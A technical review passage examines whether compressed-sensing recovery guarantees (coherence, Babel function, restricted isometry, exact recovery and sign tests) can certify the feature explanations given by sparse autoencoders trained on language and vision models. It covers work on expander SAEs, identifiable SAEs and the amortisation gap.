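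The exact recovery condition on all supports of size k implies the nullspace property. If Dh = 0 for a nonzero h, then D_S h_S = −D_rest h_rest, and multiplying by D_S⁺ gives ‖h_S‖₁ < ‖h_rest‖₁. The nullspace property implies that k-sparse codes are unique, because basis pursuit could not recover two different codes from one activation. Neither converse holds. The five-atom dictionary has unique codes at k = 2 but lacks the nullspace property of that order.

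### Coherence and the Babel function

The *coherence* μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It takes about n²/2 inner products to compute, which is easy even for a dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms. If

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

the exact recovery condition holds on every support of size k, and OMP and basis pursuit both recover every k-sparse code. Donoho and Elad had already proved this for basis pursuit, as had Gribonval and Nielsen, and Tropp extended it to OMP.

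Coherence depends on the single worst pair of atoms. The *Babel function* μ₁(k) instead measures how much one atom can overlap with k others in total. For each atom, add up its k largest absolute inner products with other atoms, then take the largest of these sums over the whole dictionary. Tropp compares the overlap to languages that sound alike, since it is easier to tell Russian from English than from Ukrainian. The corresponding guarantee is

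μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

It follows from the exact recovery condition. A wrong atom's inner products with the k true atoms sum to at most μ₁(k). Correcting for overlap among the true atoms in the pseudo-inverse enlarges this sum by a factor of at most 1/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)). The resulting bound, μ₁(k)/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)), is below 1 exactly when the inequality above holds. The coherence bound is a special case because μ₁(k) is at most kμ.

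The Babel function can guarantee recovery in far more cases than coherence can. Tropp constructs an infinite sequence of atoms in which neighbours overlap by 1/5, second neighbours by 1/25, and so on. Its coherence is 1/5, which guarantees recovery of at most two active features. But each atom's overlaps with all the others add up to at most 1/2, so the Babel function guarantees recovery of every finite combination.

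Without more information about the dictionary, though, the coherence bound cannot be improved. The three atoms at 120° in a plane have μ = 1/2, so the bound guarantees recovery for only one active feature, and basis pursuit did fail on a₁ + a₂. The five atoms have μ = 0.7, and the bound again guarantees recovery for only one. One is the correct limit for a guarantee that covers every pair, but it does not reflect that basis pursuit always works on seven of the ten pairs.

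### How few features coherence can certify

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions must have some overlap, and the *Welch bound* gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

The lower bound on coherence comes from the n × n matrix of all inner products between atoms. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues sum to n. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least n²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared inner products. Subtracting n for the diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap between distinct atoms. The largest squared overlap must be at least this average.

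For d = 768 and n = 4,096, no dictionary has a coherence below 0.0325, so the coherence condition can guarantee recovery of at most 15 active features. The small configuration in the dimension check had 40. For Gemma-2-2B, with d = 2,304 and n = 73,728, the minimum coherence is 0.0205 and the limit is 24 features, but its SAEs use 160 or 320. Guaranteeing recovery of 160 features with 73,728 atoms would require at least 42,700 dimensions.

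These limits assume a perfectly spread dictionary, which may not exist at these sizes. A random dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions typically has a coherence of about 0.19, which guarantees recovery when at most two or three features are active. Its true capacity is about 100 active features, according to the rule of thumb from the dimension check.

The limits of 15 and 24 also apply to the Babel function. As long as k is below √(n − 1), μ₁(k) is at least k times the Welch bound, because the sum of an atom's largest overlaps is smallest when all its overlaps are equal. The Babel function has an advantage for dictionaries where a few pairs of atoms overlap much more than the rest.

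The sparsity level that all these certificates guarantee grows only with the square root of d, because the Welch bound is close to 1/√d when n is much larger than d. The algorithms do far better than this on random dictionaries. *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Tropp and Gilbert, 2007) showed that OMP reliably recovers a k-sparse signal from a number of random measurements proportional to k·ln n, whereas earlier results had needed on the order of k² measurements.

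### Restricted isometry

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a condition that does not get stuck at the square root. For each k, let δ_k be the smallest number such that

(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖²

for every k-sparse z. The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) means that δ_k is small, so that the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every sparse code. Sparse combinations of atoms then behave almost as if the atoms were perpendicular, although the whole set of n atoms cannot be.

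If δ_2k < 1, any 2k atoms are linearly independent, so k-sparse codes are unique. The guarantee for basis pursuit needs a smaller constant. Candès and Tao's original condition combined δ_k with two terms that measure the overlap between separate groups of atoms. A later version by Candès, which *Greedy Signal Recovery Review* (2008) quotes, requires only δ_2k < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Others raised the limit to 0.472, then 0.497, then 0.5.

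Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, ended this series. They proved that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if

δ_tk < √((t − 1)/t)

for some t of at least 4/3. With t = 2 this becomes δ_2k < 0.707. They also showed that the limit is sharp: for any margin above it, however small, and for large enough k, there is a matrix within that margin and a k-sparse code that basis pursuit gets wrong. At order k itself, the sharp limit is δ_k < 1/3.

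For the five-atom dictionary, δ₄ is 0.995. This is below 1, so two-feature codes are unique, but far above 0.707, the limit for the basis pursuit guarantee. For single features, δ₂ is 0.7, just below that limit.

Restricted isometry also gives a guarantee under noise. If the code is exactly k-sparse, and both the noise and the tolerance have length at most η, Cai and Zhang's theorem with t = 2 bounds the error in the recovered code by

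2√(2(1 + δ_2k)) / (1 − √2·δ_2k) · η.

The factor in front of η is about 3.5 when δ_2k is 0.1, 12 when it is 0.5 and 370 when it is 0.7. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for a dictionary that barely satisfies the condition.

This property gives a weaker guarantee for OMP than for basis pursuit. For example, a dictionary could contain 100 perpendicular atoms and one more atom, g, that has an inner product of 0.0101 with each of them and otherwise lies along a new dimension. The RIP constant of this dictionary is about 0.1 at every order from 101 upwards, well below 0.707. If all 100 perpendicular atoms are active with strength 1, each has an inner product of 1 with the activation and g has 1.01, so OMP picks g first and cannot recover all 100 active atoms in 100 steps. The same construction works for any k with a constant just above 1/√k, so a guarantee that OMP succeeds in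 k steps needs a constant that shrinks as k grows. With one additional step, OMP would have found all 100 atoms and set the coefficient of g to zero.

The next table summarises the conditions. The guarantees are for exact recovery without noise.

| Condition | Covers | OMP in k steps | Basis pursuit | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 | all supports of size k | guaranteed | guaranteed | easy |
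| μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1 | all supports of size k | guaranteed | guaranteed | easy |
| Exact recovery condition | one support | guaranteed | guaranteed | easy if the support is known |
| Nullspace property | all supports of size k | not guaranteed | guaranteed, and necessary | intractable in general |
| δ_2k < 0.707 | all supports of size k | not guaranteed | guaranteed | intractable in general |

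### Why nobody can check restricted isometry on a learned dictionary

Computing δ_2k directly means examining every set of 2k atoms. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets. A fast method that works for every dictionary is unlikely to exist, because certifying the property is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm.

Coherence gives an upper bound on the restricted isometry constant, δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ, but using this bound brings back the square-root limit on the number of features that can be certified. Inserting it into Cai and Zhang's conditions certifies even fewer features than the coherence guarantee does on its own.

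Engineers avoid the problem by choosing the matrix at random. A random matrix with enough rows has the property with very high probability, so nobody needs to check the individual matrix. Lu (2026) devotes two chapters of *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* to designing matrices this way. A learned dictionary isn't chosen at random, so this assurance doesn't apply to it.

Even for random matrices, the proven sparsity limits can be far below the levels at which recovery works in practice. When d is half of n, Candes and Tao's original theorem covered codes in which at most 0.023% of the entries are active. With 4,096 atoms, that is less than one active feature. In their simulations, recovery worked up to about 17%, or roughly 700 features. They called their bounds overly pessimistic, and later work improved them.

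Restricted isometry is much easier to refute than to certify. If two atoms have an inner product of 0.8, then δ₂ and every higher constant are at least 0.8. One such pair rules out the 0.707 guarantee for the whole dictionary, even if the two atoms never fire on the same input.

### Certificates on trained sparse autoencoders

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rodrigo Mendoza-Smith, is a rare attempt to design an SAE around a recovery theorem and then measure how far the trained SAE is from meeting the theorem's conditions. Each atom can have at most s nonzero entries, at positions chosen at random before training and then fixed. Training adjusts the values at those positions, and the encoder reuses the same weights. With s = 7, this reduces the number of learned decoder values for the language model Qwen2.5-3B by a factor of 293.

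The design borrows from *expander graphs*, networks in which any small group of nodes has many different neighbours. Here the nodes are atoms and their neighbours are the coordinates where they are nonzero. Suppose that any group of up to 2k atoms touches at least a fraction 1 − γ of the coordinates it would touch if no two atoms shared one. Let β be √s times the largest absolute entry in the dictionary. It equals 1 when every atom spreads its weight evenly over its s positions, and increases as the weight becomes more concentrated. The theorem is that k-sparse codes are unique if

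2β²γ < 1.

The proof compares what each atom contributes with what can cancel. An atom's absolute entries sum to at least √s/β, so each atom in a combination contributes at least √s/β times the absolute value of its coefficient. Cancellation can occur only at shared coordinates. The expansion condition limits the number of these coordinates, and β limits the size of an atom's entry at each one. If the inequality holds, the contributions cannot fully cancel, so no combination of up to 2k atoms can sum to zero. A stronger condition, β²γ(2k + 1) < 1, bounds the Babel function and so guarantees that OMP finds the support. For this stronger condition, γ needs to cover only groups of k + 1 atoms.

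Mendoza-Smith computed the left-hand sides of both inequalities for SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with d = 512, n = 4,096 and one random seed. To estimate γ, he searched for groups of atoms with many shared coordinates. This search can only underestimate γ, so a value above 1 is a definite failure. Both left-hand sides were well above 1 for every combination of s and k.

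Most of these failures were unavoidable given the dimensions and sparsity levels chosen before training. At these dimensions, the Welch bound limits any certificate based on the Babel function to 12 active features, and the smallest k in the experiments was 16. The uniqueness condition, which requires γ below 0.5, could not be met for s = 50 or s = 200. With s = 50 and k = 16, a group of 32 atoms has 1,600 nonzero entries across 512 coordinates, so γ is at least 0.68. Only the dictionaries with s = 7 could have met the uniqueness condition, and they did not. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorems as motivation for the architecture and states explicitly that they do not certify the models in the experiments.

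Reconstruction still worked reasonably well. The next table gives results with 64 active features. *Loss recovered* is the share of the language model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale where replacing the activation with all zeros scores zero.

| Dictionary | Relative reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (an ordinary SAE) | 0.342 | 0.947 |
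| Expander, s = 200 | 0.415 | 0.902 |
| Expander, s = 50 | 0.489 | 0.859 |
| Expander, s = 7 | 0.541 | 0.817 |
| Clustered, s = 7 | 0.531 | 0.810 |

The certificates are certainly loose, but the good reconstruction that Mendoza-Smith takes as a sign of this is poor evidence for it, as the last row of the table shows. The clustered dictionary in that row is a control that destroys the expander structure by dividing the coordinates into separate blocks of seven and confining each atom to one block, so that about 56 atoms share each block. Each block has only seven dimensions, so the spark is at most 8 and codes with four or more active features are not unique in general. Yet with 64 active features, this dictionary reconstructs activations as well as the expander with the same s. Reconstruction error evidently does not indicate whether the code is unique, just as the 98% energy figure in the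 five-atom example did not show that g was wrong.

The theorems also assume that x = Dz holds exactly or nearly, and real activations don't fit that closely. Tropp notes that activations with an exact k-sparse code make up a vanishing fraction of all possible ones. For the dense dictionary, OMP reduced the relative error from 0.343 to 0.270 in one run. If the remaining error is noise, Cai and Zhang's bound would allow an error in z about as large as z itself, even with an excellent δ_2k of 0.1. So passing the certificate would not have guaranteed much for these SAEs either.

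### What a failed certificate means

The coherence, Babel function, restricted isometry and expander conditions are sufficient for recovery but not necessary, so failing one removes the guarantee but does not show that recovery will fail. For example, a random dictionary with 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms fails the coherence test at k = 4, but OMP or basis pursuit will still recover most codes with dozens of active features.

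Failure of the nullspace property is more informative, since it proves that basis pursuit gets at least one k-sparse code wrong. If the exact recovery condition fails for a given support, OMP gets at least one code on that support wrong, provided that k-sparse codes are unique. But the codes that fail may never occur, because they may need features that are never active together or a combination of signs that a non-negative SAE cannot produce.

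A failed worst-case certificate is therefore no reason to reject an explanation of a particular activation, but it removes the argument that compressed sensing theory guarantees the explanation is correct. At the dictionary sizes and numbers of active features in current SAEs, coherence is never low enough to give that guarantee, and nobody can verify that the restricted isometry condition holds.

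## Certificates for the features that actually fire together

The worst-case conditions cover every set of k atoms, but only a tiny fraction of those sets occur in the data. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible sets of active atoms, or supports, and 500 million activations can contain at most 500 million of them. To judge an explanation of one activation, a researcher needs a guarantee only for that activation's support, which takes little computation.

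### Checking a single explanation

A researcher can evaluate Tropp's exact recovery condition on the support S that an SAE reports:

1. Collect the k active atoms in D_S and compute their k × k matrix of inner products, G = D_SᵀD_S.
2. For every other atom d_j, solve G·w_j = D_Sᵀd_j. The solution w_j equals D_S⁺d_j, the strengths with which the active atoms best imitate d_j.
3. Add up the absolute entries of w_j. If the total is below 1 for every j, OMP and basis pursuit both recover any code on S.

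Most of the computation is inner products between the k active atoms and all the others, which take about as many operations as k passes through the SAE's encoder.

An atom whose total is 1 or more could displace part of the explanation, and the large entries of w_j show which active atoms it could be confused with. In the five-atom dictionary, g's total relative to {e₁, e₂} is 1.4, the sum of two entries of 0.7, so g could be confused with the pair.

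A high total can also come from many tiny overlaps. For random atoms with d = 768 and k = 40, the entries are typically about 0.03 in size and the total is about 1.15, but only 5% of each atom's squared length lies in the space spanned by the support, compared with 98% for g. This share is worth reporting next to the total because it distinguishes a specific rival from general crowding.

Among 4,096 random atoms, the largest total at k = 40 is about 1.7, so nearly every support fails the condition. The condition typically holds for up to about 20 active features, while coherence can certify only two or three.

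The condition is this strict because it covers all strengths and signs on S, whereas an explanation comes with particular signs. Tropp (2007), in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*, gives a weaker condition that uses them and goes back to Fuchs. Let s contain the signs of the k strengths. If the active atoms are linearly independent, basis pursuit recovers the code whenever

|w_jᵀs| < 1 for every atom j outside S.

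To see why, let y = D_S G⁻¹s. The inner product of y with each active atom is the sign of that atom's coefficient, so yᵀx = ‖z‖₁. The inner product of y with any other atom is w_jᵀs, which is below 1 in absolute value. If another code z′ also reproduces x, then yᵀx = yᵀDz′. Since z′ must use an atom outside S, yᵀDz′ < ‖z′‖₁, so z′ has a larger ℓ₁ norm than z.

The sign test also takes less compute. Once y is known, it requires one inner product per atom, about as much as a single encoder pass. With random atoms at k = 40, the largest value is typically about 0.9, so most supports pass.

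For an SAE with non-negative strengths, s is all ones and the absolute value can be dropped, because an atom with a negative sum could help only if its strength were negative. In the plane example, a₃ has w = (−1, −1) relative to a₁ and a₂. The signed test fails with a value of 2, but the non-negative test passes with −2, consistent with the earlier finding that non-negative codes are recoverable there.

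When noise-free activations fail the sign test, basis pursuit sometimes still succeeds, but the LASSO does not. The LASSO's penalty shrinks the strengths and leaves a residual proportional to y, so adding any atom whose value exceeds 1 to the code can lower the loss. The original SAE loss is the LASSO with a learned dictionary, so a failed sign test is a serious warning about explanations from SAEs trained with that loss.

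Passing either test does not show that S is the true support. For example, a dictionary in four dimensions could contain e₁, e₂, e₃, (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.854) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.854). The support {e₁, e₂, e₃} passes with a total of 0.9, but the activation 0.6(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) is also the sum of the other two atoms, which is a sparser explanation. Tropp's theorem assumes that S is the sparsest support. A pass shows only that the two methods would find S if the network did use it.

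Bounding the error from noise e also requires the smallest eigenvalue of G. If S is correct, a least-squares fit on S estimates the strengths with an error of at most ‖e‖ divided by the square root of that eigenvalue.

### Why average-case theory does not settle the matter

One could hope to avoid checking supports individually by showing that nearly all of them are safe. Tropp studied k atoms chosen at random from a fixed dictionary and asked how far the eigenvalues of G stray from 1. For a dictionary of at least 2d atoms whose rows are perpendicular and equally long, the expected largest deviation is at most

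C·√(μ²·k·ln(k + 1)),

provided this is less than 1. When μ is near its minimum of about 1/√d, most supports stay well conditioned until k reaches a constant fraction of d/ln d. The worst-case argument stops near √d. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) describes the demand on coherence as very mild, since a μ of order 1/ln n is enough if the atoms are spread evenly.

The theorem describes growth but gives little help at the size of real models. Tropp puts C at about 12 and acknowledges that the result beats the older one only when d is quite large. With d = 768 and n = 4,096, the version with explicit constants does not cover any support of four or more atoms, even at the lowest possible coherence. Random atoms actually behave much better than the theorem guarantees, with eigenvalues between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 for 40 atoms in 768 dimensions.

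A recovery guarantee needs more than good conditioning of most supports. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) also requires atoms outside a typical support to overlap little with it, and proves that the two properties together give stable recovery. Tropp's recovery theorem assumes one well-conditioned support and strengths with random, independent signs, so that interference mostly cancels. The strengths in a standard SAE are all positive, so this source of cancellation is missing.

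The larger difficulty is that Tropp's theorems treat every support of size k as equally likely, while real features fire in related groups. A contract written in French activates features for French, for legal vocabulary and for formal style together, and training may well give related features overlapping directions. Badly conditioned supports could therefore be common in the data even if they are a tiny fraction of all possible supports. If only one support in a million were badly conditioned, there would still be 10⁹⁰ of them, so every activation anyone ever collects could have one.

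Later work relaxes the assumption. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) lets some atoms appear more often than others and analyses the average performance of OMP and basis pursuit in that setting. *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (2013) draws whole groups of atoms, which is closer to features that fire together, although the groups are fixed in advance. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (2026) covers dictionaries in which some atoms overlap strongly, but the data use only subsets whose atoms overlap weakly. All three still need a probability model for supports, and no established one exists for the features of a language model.

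### Restricted isometry on observed supports

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces the probability model with a measurement. Like the ordinary property, its *approximate restricted isometry property* (aRIP) requires D to preserve lengths to within δ, but only for codes supported on S₁ ∪ S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the supports of the codes for two inputs drawn from the data. The difference between the two codes is supported on this union, so δ < 1 ensures that different codes give different activations.

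Other recent work still relies on conditions on the whole dictionary. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs to find directions for behaviours such as backtracking. Its recovery theorem assumes k < c/μ but leaves the constant c unspecified, so a reader cannot test the assumption on a trained SAE.

To estimate how well a set S of atoms meets their condition, Nelson and colleagues use

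tr(G_S²)/|S| − 1.

This is the mean squared deviation of the eigenvalues from 1. It also equals the sum of an atom's squared overlaps with the others in S, averaged over S. Checking all pairs of inputs would take too long, so S is the 2k atoms with the largest encoder outputs on a single input, as a stand-in for two supports that interfere strongly. With d = 768 and k = 40, random atoms would give about 0.10.

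δ depends on the worst eigenvalue, but the score is an average. If 80 atoms are all perpendicular except for two that are identical, their score is 0.025, a quarter of the value for random atoms, yet δ is 1 and codes that use the duplicated atom are not unique. For 80 atoms, the score guarantees δ < 1 only when it is below 1/80, or 0.0125. The published scores range from 0.095 to 0.230, so they don't establish the abstract's claim that the learned dictionaries satisfy the approximate condition. Computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues of each 80 × 80 matrix would show whether the condition holds for the sets tested, and would take very little compute.

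### Stable dictionaries and unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs give approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. They first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For k = 2, they use e₁, e₂ and two more atoms in the same plane, for example (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). Either pair can reproduce every point in the plane exactly. The activation e₁ + e₂ is also 0.745 times the sum of the other two atoms, so two encoders can share this dictionary, reconstruct the activation equally well and represent it with entirely different features.

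The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist using an extreme case in which all n atoms lie in a k-dimensional space. It does not estimate how often trained dictionaries have the problem. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* bounds the error in the codes and reaches a similar conclusion, that even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee the correct strengths.

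Their positive theorem takes two trained SAEs and assumes the following:

- Both satisfy the approximate isometry condition with some δ < 1.
- For every atom, the data contain two supports that share that atom and no other.
- The codes on each observed support fill a region of positive volume, so they vary in all k directions.
- Activations are bounded, and both SAEs reconstruct every one of them to within a small error ε.

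The two dictionaries and their codes then agree, up to order and sign, with differences that shrink to zero as ε does.

The proof first matches supports and then atoms. Activations that share a support in one SAE span a k-dimensional subspace. The other SAE reconstructs them too, so one of its supports must span nearly the same subspace. If two supports share only atom i, their subspaces meet in a single line, the direction of atom i. The matching subspaces in the other SAE must also meet in a single line close to it, and the isometry condition forces that line to be the direction of an atom.

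While formalising this proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about variation in the codes was too weak, because the activations used to match a support must also share a support in the second SAE. They strengthened the assumption and repaired the proof. Lean now verifies the explicit bounds, but the argument that the new assumption supplies suitable activations is still a conventional written proof.

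None of the experiments satisfies the theorem's limit on ε, which in the most favourable case at k = 40 is about 0.7% of an activation's length. The best SAE on a real language model had a reconstruction error of about 38%, and the best one on synthetic data about 3%. Without further information, the proof can guarantee only a tolerance below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ at these sizes, because it allows for all 10⁹⁶ supports that the second SAE might use. The theorem explains what makes codes stable as reconstruction error approaches zero, but evidence that an SAE with ordinary errors has stable codes has to come from comparing runs.

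### What happened when they retrained

Nelson and colleagues trained four variants several times each, from different random starts. AbsTopK keeps the k encoder outputs with the largest absolute values, so strengths can be negative. iSAE adds a training penalty on the isometry score, and iSAE-ME also replaces the one-pass encoder with five refinement steps. All four had d = 768, n = 4,096 and k = 40. The experiments used synthetic activations, built from known atoms without noise, and real activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2.

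In the table, overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the atoms. The OMP column gives the same overlap for codes that OMP computed from the learned dictionaries. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms.

| Data | Variant | Squared error | Isometry score | Overlap, SAE | Overlap, OMP | Dictionary similarity |
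|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random atoms | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic, clustered atoms | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
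| | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
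| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

On synthetic data with random atoms, overlap rose from 0.113 to 0.997, or from about 8 shared features out of 40 to nearly all of them. Some of this gain comes from the set-up, because the true codes had negative strengths, which TopK cannot produce. The isometry score hardly changed, so better conditioning doesn't explain the gain. With clustered atoms, iSAE-ME had the worst isometry score of the four variants but by far the most stable codes.

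The best overlap on Pythia was 0.631, or about 31 shared features out of 40. It came from AbsTopK, which has no isometry penalty and has the same score as the much less stable TopK. Adding the penalty brought the score close to the value for random atoms. It also made the OMP codes more reproducible, as the theory would suggest, but made the SAE's own codes less reproducible. The multi-step encoder, which had helped a lot on synthetic data, reduced overlap to 0.375 while giving the best reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training failed to reach a good solution.

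So the isometry score is a poor predictor of whether an SAE's own codes will be stable. It did a little better for pursuit codes, since the variant with the lowest score also had the highest OMP overlap on both real models.

Between AbsTopK runs on Pythia, feature strengths were more stable than supports. Roughly 9 of the 40 features changed, but the codes differed by only about 21% of their typical length. The features that changed must have been mostly weak, together accounting for around 5% of the code's squared length. In a list of 40 features from such an SAE, the strongest deserve more trust than the weakest. A standard benchmark would not have revealed any of this, because probing accuracy for known concepts was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four variants.

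### Coherent dictionaries, incoherent selections

A dictionary can look bad as a whole and good on each input. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit, a simpler relative of OMP that subtracts each chosen atom's contribution without refitting the earlier ones. They trained it on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and 10 active per image, and computed the Babel function for the full dictionary and for the atoms active together. Higher values mean more overlap. The matching-pursuit SAE had a more coherent dictionary than the one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it selected for a given image were less coherent. The same pattern appeared on four large vision models. (One sentence in the appendix swaps "low" and "higher", but the definition, the main text and the captions agree on this direction.)

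This SAE would thus rank last by a certificate for the whole dictionary and first by a check on co-active atoms. Neither ranking shows which SAE finds the right features. Matching pursuit avoids selecting overlapping atoms by construction, whether or not their features are present. Suppose two features with an overlap of 0.9 are both active at strength 1. Matching pursuit gives the first atom a strength of 1.9, and the residual then has an inner product of only 0.19 with the second. Another atom can easily have a larger inner product and be selected instead, so the selected atoms may overlap little even though a real feature is missing.

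If the atoms in S overlap little, their strengths are well determined once S is fixed. Whether S was the right choice depends on the atoms left out. The exact recovery test would flag an omitted atom that nearly duplicates an active one.

A more drastic remedy is to penalise overlap between all atoms. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) did this for an SAE with 65,536 atoms on Gemma-2-2B. Among features that fired at least once in the test set, overlap was highest without the penalty, so training alone doesn't push atoms apart. After the language model was adapted to the SAE, its accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly with the penalty's strength. But the penalty treats all pairs alike, including the many that never fire on the same input.

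### The supports come from the tool under test

Every check on observed supports is circular, because the SAE being tested determines which supports are observed. In the five-atom dictionary, suppose the true activation is e₁ + e₂ and the SAE represents it with g alone. The exact recovery test on {g} gives a largest total of 0.7, which passes comfortably, while the true support {e₁, e₂} fails, so a researcher who preferred explanations that pass would choose the wrong one.

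Training on the isometry score creates another problem, because an SAE can lower the score by using different atoms without any change in how the network arranges its features. On Pythia, the score dropped from 0.183 to 0.114 while the language model stayed the same, so the drop came from changes in the SAE.

The approximate isometry condition doesn't cover an atom that never fires, because that atom appears in no observed support. The exact recovery test does a little better, because it compares S with every atom in the dictionary, including those that never fire. Researchers can also add supports that OMP finds on the same activations, or supports from SAEs trained with other random seeds. But if a true feature has no atom in any of these dictionaries, no calculation on their atoms can reveal it.

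## Choosing between a one-pass encoder and a pursuit

The guarantees for basis pursuit and OMP apply to algorithms that solve a new problem for each activation, whereas a standard SAE encoder uses the same weights for all activations. Statisticians call the encoder's approach *amortised* inference, and the accuracy it loses compared with solving for each activation is the *amortisation gap*.

### Why one pass cannot recover every code

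In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that the gap is never zero when there are more features than dimensions. They assume that any combination of up to k features can occur, with k at least 2, and that D satisfies the restricted isometry property. Compressed sensing can then recover every code, but an encoder with one linear map and a ReLU cannot.

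The proof combines the encoder's matrix W and the dictionary D into a single n × n matrix, M = WD. For a code z, the encoder applies the ReLU to the values Mz. Suppose only feature i is active, with strength 1. The encoder is right only if value i is 1. If feature j becomes active too, value i must still be 1. Since the map is linear, feature j must contribute nothing to value i, so M_ij = 0. The same holds for every pair, so M is the identity matrix, which has rank n. But W acts on activations with d entries, so the rank of M is at most d, which is a contradiction because d is smaller than n.

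Adding an offset still leaves the rank at n, because the diagonal entries of M may then differ from 1 but still can't be zero. The argument also applies to a TopK encoder if strengths vary, because TopK outputs the raw values of the entries it keeps.

The theorem covers exact recovery of the strengths, not the size of the error. In the plane example, the ReLU readout of a₁ + a₂ halved both strengths but had the right support, and a least-squares refit on that support restores them. So an encoder with a nonzero gap can still identify the right features. The bound by Garg and colleagues on approximate linear readout is a better guide to when it won't.

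### Why older guarantees for autoencoders still hold

Some older theorems seem to contradict this result. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) shows that a one-pass encoder can recover sparse codes approximately, with high probability. The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each true atom and uses an offset to subtract the average interference caused by the other features. The remaining error is the interference's deviation from its average, which is small if the atoms overlap little and the features are active independently. The feature strengths must also be non-negative and bounded.

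O'Neill and colleagues explain that the two kinds of result concern different questions. The older theorems cover typical codes drawn from a random distribution and allow approximate recovery, whereas the amortisation gap theorem requires exact recovery of every code. Some of the older theorems also assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. Both kinds of result can hold because an encoder can be nearly right on most inputs and still fail on some.

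The older guarantees are less reassuring for language models than they sound. Features that fire in related groups are not independent, so the interference can be far from its average when a whole group is active. The error measure is also lenient, because Arpit and colleagues average the absolute error over all n features. With 4,096 features and 40 active at strength 1, an encoder that always returned zeros would have an average error of about 0.01.

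### Measuring the gap with known features

O'Neill and colleagues compared the SAE encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds hidden layers before the output, and with methods that optimise each code separately. Their synthetic data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. Their score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each true feature with a different learned one and averages the absolute correlations between their strengths. A score of 1 means the codes are correct up to order and scale.

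| What the method was given | Result for the codes |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder |
| The true dictionary | MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and per-input optimisation scored highest |
| Neither | Per-input sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods |

This setup falls just short of the 10 dimensions that the rule of thumb requires, so even a good pursuit would struggle. A larger run with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, had 200 dimensions, more than the required 156. The MLP's lead over the SAE encoder was slightly larger in that run, with the true codes as training targets.

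The comparison with sparse coding is flawed because half of the true strengths were negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output negative numbers, while sparse coding can. Part of sparse coding's lead may therefore be unrelated to amortisation.

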